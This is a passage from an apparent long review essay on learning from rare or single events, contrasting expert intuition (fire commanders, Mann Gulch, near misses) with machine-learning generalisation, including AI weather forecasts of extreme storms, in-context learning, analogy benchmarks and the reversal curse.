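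The commander then imagines doing this at this particular building. If it seems likely to work, the crew starts. If the commander realises that residents are still coming down the stairs, he or she may need to change the plan, for example by taking the hose up a ladder. If no change would make the plan work, the commander rejects it and imagines the next most familiar action. The commander never needs to list all the options and score them.

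The expectations also help when the commander has misread the situation. In his book *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire didn't die down as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He avoided the wrong lesson because he knew what a normal kitchen fire was like and noticed that this one was different.

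The interviews are limited evidence because the commanders were describing their own thinking, in most cases within a year of the incident, and people don't always know how they reached a decision. Klein and colleagues tried to avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear by first asking questions that invited commanders to describe comparing options. They also say they had to infer a lot to identify the decision points. The study examined how commanders decide, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often their decisions succeeded.

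The commanders also had two decades of fires to draw on, rather than one event, and could treat even an unusual fire as a version of something familiar. The study shows that experience can help people act quickly in a new situation, but it provides little evidence about situations that resemble nothing they have seen.

### Mann Gulch

The Mann Gulch fire of August 1949 gives evidence for both sides. Fifteen firefighters parachuted into the gulch, a steep valley in Montana, and met another who was already on the ground. Thirteen of the 16 died. Karl Weick, who studied organisations, analysed the disaster in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), using Norman Maclean's book about it.

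The men expected a "10 o'clock fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Weick thinks this expectation made them slow to notice how dangerous the fire was. One stopped to take photographs, and the foreman, Wagner Dodge, took time to eat. Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was coming uphill towards them. He turned the crew around and told them to drop their tools.

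According to Weick, this was when the men stopped understanding what was happening. They had been a crew fighting a small fire and were now running from a large one without their equipment. With the flames close behind, Dodge lit another fire in the grass in front of him. He called to the others to join him in the burnt area, but nobody did. He lay down in the ashes and survived because the main fire had no grass left to burn there. Two of the younger men escaped through a gap in the rocks at the top of the slope.

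A sceptic can point out that 16 people saw the same fire, most of them held on to the wrong idea of it, and even Dodge was slow to change his mind. But Dodge also invented a solution in seconds. He said he hadn't been taught it, although people on the Great Plains had used similar fires long before. He must have known that fire can't cross burned ground, and using this fact in a way that was new to him is much like building a new concept from familiar parts.

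Dodge's idea saved only himself. To the others, a foreman lighting a fire in front of them may have looked insane, and he had no time to explain. So in a crisis, one person's good idea isn't enough if the others don't understand it. But we should be careful about drawing general lessons from Mann Gulch. It was one fire, Weick was writing more than 40 years later, and nobody could ask the men who died what they had been thinking.

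### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*, they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

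Misleading feedback can make someone more confident in a wrong idea. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of his ability to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

A new crisis may meet the conditions for some decisions and not for others:

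| Decision | Do familiar signs still predict the outcome? | When does the person find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting a larger version of a familiar fire | Mostly, until the building behaves differently | Within minutes |
| Nursing patients with a new virus | For some signs | Within hours or days |
| Closing schools in a new epidemic | Nobody knows at first | Weeks later, mixed with the effects of other measures |
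| Going to war | Rarely | Often years later |

If an event is new only to the person facing it, someone else's intuition may meet both conditions. If two familiar emergencies happen together, the experts on each are probably reliable about their own emergency, but not about how the two will affect each other. In a record flood, an engineer's intuition may be reliable only until the water tops the levee.

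A crisis with a new cause is the hardest case. Experienced nurses can usually tell when a patient is getting worse, but some early COVID-19 patients had dangerously low oxygen without seeming short of breath. Nurses had to measure oxygen levels instead of relying on how patients looked. However, nurses on a busy ward got feedback on many patients within weeks, so they could develop reliable intuitions during the crisis. Ministers deciding on a lockdown had no such practice. Some unprecedented crises therefore meet Kahneman and Klein's test, but mostly for people treating patients or fighting fires, and much less for those setting national policy.

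### Near misses and events that might have happened

Organisations can't make rare disasters happen more often to get more practice. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argue that an organisation can learn more from one event by recording it in more detail and asking people with different roles and aims to interpret it. For example, a surgeon, a nurse and a hospital's accountant will notice different things about the same emergency.

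An organization can also study accidents that nearly happened. Airlines have few collisions, but pilots report many occasions when two planes came too close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's nurses catch 20 dangerous drug errors a year and miss one in every 50 such errors. The hospital should expect a missed error to harm a patient about once every two and a half years. It can make this estimate before anyone gets hurt, and study the 20 caught errors to find their causes.

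March and colleagues point out that a near miss is ambiguous. It could mean that the system is dangerous, because an accident almost happened, or that it is safe, because someone prevented one. NASA wrongly took near misses with the space shuttle as evidence of safety. Insulating foam had hit the shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

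The other method is to imagine how the event could have gone differently. After an outbreak, a health department might ask what it would have done if the virus had been ten times as deadly, or if people had spread it before they had symptoms. Hallett similarly recommends that planners consider diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to 10% or more of those infected, and decide in advance which measures would be reasonable for each. This would make planners less likely to base the whole plan on one past pandemic.

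But imagining an event only helps if someone acts on it. In 2016, British officials ran an exercise about a MERS outbreak, but the 2011 strategy stayed the same.

An organisation can also invent lessons this way. People who already believe that a slow decision caused a disaster will easily imagine that a faster one would have prevented it, and nobody can rerun the event to check. Knowing the outcome makes this worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different outcomes, and people thought the one they heard had been more likely all along.

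Near misses can help test a lesson drawn from one accident. If investigators think that tired staff caused the accident, they should say what they expect to find in the near misses before looking at them, such as a higher rate at the end of long shifts. They also need to check how many ordinary shifts were just as long. If long shifts are no more common before a near miss than on any other day, the investigators should look for another cause.

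## The view that machine learning is bound to its training data

A machine-learning system may have millions of cases to learn from, while an organisation that has been through one disaster has very few. But on this view, those millions help the system only with new cases that resemble them, so it could perform very well in ordinary times and still fail in the first week of a new kind of crisis.

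Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, holds a version of this view. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expects another student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, to have the better career.

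One explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving, which may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and he thinks people learn those better than machines do too. He concludes that people have a better way of learning as well as better prior knowledge, and he believes researchers can build something similar into machines. This is an expert's opinion, but he gave no measurements, and his company is looking for such a method.

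According to Ilievski and colleagues, people tend to form a few concepts, often about causes, which they can combine or adapt to a new setting, while most machine-learning systems learn statistical patterns. These patterns can apply somewhat beyond the training data, but they fail on tasks too far from it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that no machine will ever match people's general intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of past data can represent.

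### What a test score guarantees

These claims rest on a simple piece of statistics. Developers usually keep some cases out of training and then count how many of them the system gets wrong. This measured error is the empirical risk, R̂. For n test cases:

R̂ = (1/n) × (the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all n cases)

Here f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to case i, and yᵢ is the right answer. The loss, ℓ, is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The true risk, R, is the average loss over all the cases the system could be given, weighted by how common each kind is. Nobody can measure R directly, so developers estimate it with R̂.

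In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that shows how good the estimate is. For any margin ε:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 test cases, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is about 0.014. So we can be 95% confident that the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. If a system gets 2% of the test cases wrong, its true error is very unlikely to be above 3.4%. The guarantee holds however the system works, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands.

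For a test to show how well a system will handle later cases, the test cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution as those later cases, and they must not have influenced the system's training. Tests of large language models often fail the second condition, because the models' training data include so much of the internet. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on tests published afterwards.

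Landgrebe and Smith give a similar example from programming. Leading models scored above 70% on a public set of software problems, but comparable models scored about 23% on a newer set that included unpublished code. The newer problems were also longer and harder, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the older problems being in the models' training data.

### When some of the cases are new

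A crisis breaks the other condition, that test cases and later cases come from the same distribution. Suppose a system had a 2% error rate before the crisis. Now 30% of its cases are of a kind that appeared in neither the training data nor the test, and its error rate on the other 70% is still 2%. If e is its error rate on the new kind, then:

total error = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × e

The error rate on the new kind of case, e, could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. We can't tell from the old test score where in that range it falls. Another million test cases from before the crisis wouldn't help, because none of them would be of the new kind.

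Checking the system's answers on 100 randomly chosen cases of the new kind would help a lot. Hoeffding's inequality would then put e within about 14 percentage points of the measured error, and the total within about four. But in a crisis it may take weeks to learn the right answers to those cases.

Ilievski and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits how well even a clever method can do, on average, on new cases without any data about them. According to the theorem, without prior knowledge, every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible situations. Suppose two patients have a new illness, and each may or may not need intensive care. There are four possible combinations of right answers. Whatever a program predicts, it will be right about both patients in one combination, about one patient in two combinations, and about neither in the fourth. On average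 it gets one out of two right, the same as guessing.

To do better, the program needs a reason to think that some combinations are more likely than others, and so does a doctor. The theorem shows that any person or machine that handles new cases well must be relying on an assumption that fits those cases. It doesn't show that people can handle new cases and machines can't.

### Shortcuts

A system can also fail on cases that look ordinary. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe a program trained to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. Many of the insects are on leaves, so the program learns to associate leaves with insects and may miss an insect on a different background. This is shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. Similarly, Ilievski and colleagues point out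 that a program could tell oranges from avocados by colour alone.

A normal test won't reveal the shortcut, because its score is accurate only for photographs like those in the test. Suppose 98% of the test photographs show either an insect on leaves or no insect and no leaves. A program that detects only leaves will get 98% right. In a city where only half the photographs fit that pattern, it will get 50% right.

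Shortcuts are common because many different rules fit the same training data, just as different explanations fit the oyster dinner, and neural networks tend to learn simple ones. Maier and colleagues argue that this problem will persist even as models and datasets grow.

A crisis can easily make a learned shortcut fail. For example, a program trained on a hospital's X-rays might learn that images from the portable machine usually show pneumonia, because the hospital uses that machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. If the hospital then uses it for everyone during an epidemic, to keep infected people out of the corridors, the program will raise false alarms. As with the hazy X-rays of early 2020, a check for unfamiliar images might not catch the problem.

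### A weather model without the strongest storms

Weather forecasting is the clearest test of this view. Researchers know which years of data a model trained on, and they learn within days whether a forecast was right. They can also compare AI models with physics-based ones, which use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models instead learn from decades of records to predict the weather a few hours ahead, then repeat that step to forecast several days ahead.

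In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but doesn't appear in the records. The researchers created artificial ones by deleting strong tropical cyclones from the data for 1979 to 2015 and training the model, FourCastNet, on the rest. They then tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

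They made five versions of the training data and trained five models on each, because training results vary by chance. The table combines the results for the two versions that each left out one ocean's storms.

| What the researchers left out of training | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About the same |
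| All data with a tropical storm of Category 3 or above | Much too weak, usually no stronger than Category 3 |
| Strong storms in the western Pacific only, or in the North Atlantic only | Worse than with all the data, but many storms in that ocean reached Category 5 |

The random deletion shows that the problem was the lack of strong storms, not the smaller amount of data. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023, but every forecast from these models had the storm weakening at first. People relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate hurricane.

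This did not show up in the usual scores, because strong storms are too rare to have much effect on an average. The models trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms.

However, the models trained without strong Pacific storms could still forecast many of them, apparently by using what they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. They forecast three of the 13 Pacific storms about as well as the models trained on the full dataset did. This transfer between oceans surprised Sun and colleagues, because the input data implicitly contain information about location, which could have kept the models from applying what they learned in one region to another.

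The reduced data also included storms from outside the tropics with air pressure as low as in a Category 5 cyclone, but these didn't help. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature differences between air masses drive the storms outside the tropics, so their winds behave differently. The models did more than memorise, but they achieved only near transfer. In the terms used for human analogies, they applied what they had learned to storms with the same structure, but not to storms that shared only one striking feature, their low pressure.

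Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model, because each of the 25 training runs took about a week on four specialised chips. They expect the result to apply to other AI weather models that learn in a similar way, but they haven't shown that it does, or that it holds for other kinds of extreme weather.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several models without retraining them. They divided the world's land into small squares and found each square's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. Weather in 2020 broke these records in about 163,000 cases for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it breaks records in neighbouring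 squares.

Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and all of them forecast wind better. But HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than every AI model at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. The more a temperature exceeded the old record, the further their forecasts fell short, as if held near the old maximum. The results for 2018 were similar.

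The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data. So in a crisis, agreement between several models may look like independent confirmation when it isn't.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute this conclusion. They argue that the AI models' forecasts were mild because of what developers had trained the models to produce. Suppose, for illustration, that tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 35°C and a 20% chance of reaching a record 41°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error should forecast the average, 36.2°C, rather than the record, even if it has the odds exactly right.

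Wessel and colleagues therefore tested newer AI models that produce dozens of possible forecasts and so give a probability for each outcome. They compared two of these, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's own set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. The AI models predicted record heat better in every region studied. Three days ahead, they scored 21% and 24% better on whether a record would occur. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while 9% to 21% were hotter than all of an AI model's forecasts. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9% to 16%, but the corrected forecasts still gave less accurate probabilities than the AI models.

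This is strong evidence against the idea that AI models can't forecast a local heat record. Zhang and colleagues had expected this newer type of model to have similar difficulty with records. Averaging can explain why the older AI models predicted too few records, but not why HRES came closer to the temperatures on record days. In the example, a single physics-based run would forecast 41°C on a fifth of such days, though not necessarily on the right ones. If it had no better information than the AI model, its forecasts on the record days would also be 4.8°C too low on average.

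The newer result covers only temperature in a single year, and the ranking of the models depended partly on which dataset the researchers treated as the truth, so they also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models did better again, but about half of the stations' records were still hotter than any AI model had forecast.

A local record is also an easier test than the one Sun and colleagues set. A temperature that is new to London in July may be common in Madrid, so a model's training data may include many similar cases from elsewhere. The record rain in Dubai in 2024 may be another example. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Zhang and colleagues report that an AI model called GraphCast predicted it well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out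 limits on what AI models can do beyond their training data.

### Newer models and cyclones

Newer AI models have also improved at forecasting cyclones, but unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 41 storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's location better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90% of them. It still underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics-based forecasts predicted more accurately.

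This difference makes sense if the models depend on familiar cases. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare, while extreme strength is rare by definition. But paths can also be unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted their paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

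Developers have since improved AI predictions of storm strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on general weather data and a special database of cyclones. It predicts storm strength better than a specialised physics-based model, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used its predictions. So an AI model's weakness on strong storms isn't permanent, but the developers added data about cyclones, as someone who thinks these models depend on their data would have advised.

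### Cases that never happened

If a model needs examples of extreme events, researchers could try simulating them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the weather at the start of a simulation that would send the storm towards the United States, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm had a similar path to Sandy's and even lower pressure at its centre. They did the same with four other hurricanes, and suggest that such storms could be useful as training data and in emergency planning.

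Sun and colleagues are more hopeful about simulating extreme storms with physics-based models than with generative AI, which hasn't yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data. Giving rare storms more weight in training wouldn't be enough if the data contain no such storm. Building a physical law into the model might not help either, because the FourCastNet models trained on all the data forecast Category 5 storms fairly well even though they got the balance between wind and pressure wrong near the centre of a storm.

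People also have trouble preparing for events beyond the record. Zhang and colleagues note that disaster preparations depend heavily on what happened in recent decades, so damage tends to be greatest after a long quiet period or when an event far exceeds the old record. The American homeowners who dropped their flood insurance after a few dry years behaved similarly.

But people can use theory to go beyond their experience. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* describes how Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel used physical models in 2015 to estimate how high the sea could rise in cyclones worse than any on record. Nobody could have worked this out from the records alone. An AI model can benefit from the same theory if its training data includes simulated storms.

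This works for storms because the physics of the atmosphere is well understood. It would be much harder for a new virus or a financial panic, where the people building the simulation would have to assume how the virus spreads or how frightened investors behave. If those assumptions were wrong, the model would learn the same mistakes, and adding more simulated cases would not correct them. For an event with a new cause, synthetic data can prepare a model only for possibilities that somebody has already thought of.

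### A missing guarantee or an impossibility?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument for impossibility uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average over all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round. Starting with $1,000, that player has about $5 left after 100 rounds, while the average over all possible players is more than $130,000.

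The gamble shows how an average can mislead, but not that a machine can't learn. The multipliers and odds never change, so a program could estimate them from past rounds and warn the player to stop. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are less regular than this gamble. Their argument then depends on the claim that nothing useful stays the same from the past to the future, and the weather evidence counts against that. They regard all of nature as complex in their sense, yet AI models forecast the weather well several days ahead, and FourCastNet applied patterns learned in one ocean to another. They accept that partial models can work for limited purposes, but that may be all an adviser in a crisis needs.

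Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain can respond suitably to such situations "without any preparation". The evidence doesn't support this. The fire commanders who acted quickly had decades of experience, and even Wagner Dodge's escape fire drew on what he already knew about fire. People also have only a sample of the past to learn from. If that rules out intelligence in machines, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why it doesn't do so in people, and why machines could never have whatever advantage people have.

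Their mathematics shows only that a low error in testing "provides no guarantee as to future performance" when the cases change, which doesn't prove that the system will fail. In the earlier example, the total error could be 31.4% or 1.4%. A system may do well on new cases if they share enough structure with old ones, or if it can use facts about the crisis supplied in its input, as proponents of the next view claim.

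The lack of a guarantee is still a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to trust the system. Sun and colleagues say the burden of proof is on whoever claims a model can go beyond its training data. Their experiment shows how such proof could be produced, by removing the most extreme known cases from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on those cases. A weather service could do this with a small model, but a hospital or ministry using a commercial large language model usually can't, because it can't retrain the model or find out exactly what was in the training data.

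## The view that large AI models already learn from single cases

A hospital that can't retrain a commercial language model can still type the facts of a new crisis into it, and on this view that may be enough. Training on a vast range of text teaches a model facts and how to use new information, so it can learn from one example in its input. This training prepares the model much as thousands of earlier meals prepared the diner to learn from one plate of oysters. Ilievski and colleagues also say that people can generalise from a few samples because of lifelong experience, and that machines which learn from a few examples mimic some aspects of this.

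If the view is right, a new virus doesn't have to be in the training data, because a doctor can describe it to the model.

### A made-up rule, shown once

Suppose someone tells a large language model that "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "dax fep" means "red red red", then asks what "wif fep" means. The model splits the text into words or parts of words and represents each as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention updates each word's numbers using those of earlier words, giving the most weight to the words that match best. By the last layer, the numbers at the end of the question can reflect both that "fep" went with repeating a word three times and that "wif" went with green. The model converts these numbers into a probability for every possible next word. If "green" is the most probable, the model adds it to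 the text and repeats the calculation until it has produced "green green green".

The weights determine how attention combines the words, but the example changes only these temporary numbers.

Researchers partly understand how this works. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described parts of a network, called induction heads, that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. Copying alone can't answer the "wif fep" question, because "green green green" hasn't appeared before. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traces a more abstract mechanism in small open models. The first stage converts words into roles, such as "first word" or "repeat of the first word". The second predicts which role comes next, and the third finds the word that fills it. To test this, the researchers copied internal activity from one input to another and checked whether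 the answer changed. They found the same circuit whether they gave a model one example or ten, and more examples strengthened its effect.

But a few examples aren't always enough. In one task, the models had to replace the first letter of a string with the letter before it in the alphabet, turning "b c d" into "a c d". After two examples, a Gemma model always copied the last letter but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time.

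### Learning how to learn

Models probably acquire this ability because documents often introduce a name or term and then use it again. A model that makes use of the first mention will predict the later ones better. Many researchers see this as a form of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many different tasks and so gets better at learning the next one. Using the symbols from the last section, the two kinds of training have different aims:

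- ordinary training makes the average of ℓ(f(x), y) small over many cases;
- meta-learning makes the average of ℓ(f(S, x), y) small over many tasks, where S is the set of examples that comes with each task.

If "fep" means something different in every task, storing one meaning in the network's weights doesn't help, so the network does better by learning how to work out the meaning from S.

*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link between one form of meta-learning and Bayes' rule, in which training gives the network a prior over tasks. In the example, "fep" might mean "say the previous word three times", or it might turn any word into "red red red". Both rules fit the single example perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the prior. If the first kind of rule was 99 times as common as the second in the training tasks, an ideal learner would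 be 99% sure that "green fep" means "green green green".

The made-up words come from *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). Lake and Baroni were responding to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks can't reliably recombine known parts the way a child who learns to "skip" can also "skip backwards". They trained a small network, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 tasks, each with its own invented vocabulary and rules. They then gave the network and 25 people the same new task, with 14 examples to study and ten new instructions to carry out.

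People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training. In another test, the network received only one example of the instruction "jump" and then had to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". It got 99.8% right, compared with less than 1% for a network of the same design with ordinary training.

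That was a clear success for learning from one example, but the same method failed completely when the instructions required longer answers than in training or used certain new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new task resembles the training tasks, even if the words and combinations are new. So the limit described in the last section still applies, but to kinds of task rather than individual cases. A large language model has trained on far more kinds of task than Lake and Baroni's network. Its training data may not mention a particular virus, but it includes many descriptions of new diseases followed by sensible conclusions about them. The model could still fail when an event requires an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

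### Changing the weights for one case

Test-time training does change a model's weights, but only briefly, since the old weights can be restored afterwards. Before the model answers a question, a program finds or creates material similar to the case and trains the model on it for a few steps. Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun did this in 2024 with documents similar to the text a model was working on. A hospital might use notes on its first ten patients, although the model could then learn details specific to those ten.

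A more surprising result came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small AI model for mathematics on a single problem each. Training on one of these problems raised the model's score on 500 other problems from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

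The details make this look less like learning from one event. One problem that worked well was about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model could already do most of it, and its most common answer, 12.7, was more accurate than the 12.8 that the dataset gave as correct. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, so the model made more than 100,000 attempts in the first 100 steps. Wang and colleagues also found that encouraging varied answers, with no reward for correct ones, raised the score by 27.4 points. With some other problems, much of the improvement may have come from the model learning to format its answers correctly.

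Training on a single problem seems mainly to have brought out abilities the model already had. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology. This supports the claim that broad training prepares a model to get a lot from one example. But the method needs a question whose answer a program can check, and people rarely have one at the start of a crisis.

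### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If models learn from single cases as people do, they should also be able to apply a pattern to new material. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested this with several kinds of puzzle. In one, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to work out what "i j k l" becomes. Most people say "i j k m". GPT-3, an OpenAI model, did better than the average of 57 students on most types of letter puzzle, without any training on the task.

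Puzzles like these are decades old, so GPT-3 may have been trained on similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore changed the puzzles but kept the reasoning they require the same. They showed the solver a shuffled alphabet or replaced letters with symbols. They also changed puzzles in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of digits.

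| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter puzzles, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Digit grid with the gap in the usual corner | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grid with the gap in a random place | 77% | 48% |
| Grid with symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the familiar grid but much worse when the gap moved, even though it could correctly say where the gap was. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference. On the simplest letter puzzles, people did about equally well with all the alphabets, while the models' scores dropped sharply when the alphabet changed. But people also did poorly on the hardest letter puzzles, getting 26% right compared with GPT-4's 20%.

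Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count positions, it did about as well as people. Difficulty with counting is a reasonable explanation for some of the failures, but not all. The models Lewis and Mitchell tested could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, and moving the gap in a grid puzzle doesn't add to the counting.

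These scores are now dated, since they come from models released between 2022 and 2023. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3, from 2024, matched people on a different analogy task that drew on the meanings of words. Counting has also improved. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters. They got 80.3% right when answering immediately and 99.3% when they reasoned at length first. If trouble with counting held GPT-4 back, newer models should do much better with shuffled alphabets, but a counting test can't confirm that.

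Newer models can still be misled by familiar material. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that need an inventive answer with altered versions that contain no trick. For example, a well-known riddle might depend on the reader assuming that a surgeon is a man, while the altered version says that the surgeon is the boy's father. A model that recognises the riddle may still give the old answer. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the originals right but only 30.1% of the altered ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 91.1% to 43.5%, and the older GPT-4.1 fell to 46.6%, so the newer models weren't clearly better. This test differs from the shuffled alphabets and is closer to the problem of the hazy X-rays in early 2020, where a new case looked like an old one.

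### When the conversation ends

A model loses what it learns from its input when the conversation ends, unless someone saves that information and supplies it again. Over a long crisis, there may be too much to include. Training the model on the new information stores it in the weights, but the model then uses it less flexibly than it would if the information were in its input.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with each fact worded 30 different ways. When questions followed the order used in training, the model answered correctly 50% of the time if it had to supply the description and 96.7% if it had to supply the name. When questions reversed the order, it got almost nothing right. After training on facts that put the name first, given the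 description, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one. Yet a model like GPT-4 can easily answer in both directions when the fact is in its input.

This happens because training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" requires a model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. In a crisis, a model trained on bulletins that name a new disease and then list its symptoms might have the same problem when a doctor starts with the symptoms.

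More data alone doesn't solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, write that it remains even after training on trillions of words or parts of words, because many facts appear too rarely. They improved results by also training models on reversed text. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirm that models trained in the ordinary way score near 0% on reversed facts. They then hid parts of each fact during training and made the model fill them in, which raised a small Gemma model's accuracy to 45.0% for invented celebrities and 16.7% for facts about nonsense words. This worked only if the model sometimes had to fill in the name or word that came first in the fact. Even then, the network seemed to store the fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The method helps if developers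 know beforehand which questions people will ask, but in a new crisis they often don't.

### Plato, codebooks and mazes

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that the reversal curse is part of a wider problem. They say that what AI systems store in their weights mostly doesn't support latent learning, the kind Blodgett's rats showed when they learned a maze before there was food in it. They explain the claim with a model that has trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle":

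| What the model has in its input | Question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| Only the question | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| "Plato taught Aristotle" | Who taught Aristotle? | Right |
| Only the question | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

The second row shows that the model has stored the fact, and the third shows that it can reverse a fact it reads. It fails in the fourth row because it can't recall the fact and reverse it at the same time. To test this, the researchers trained networks from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data.

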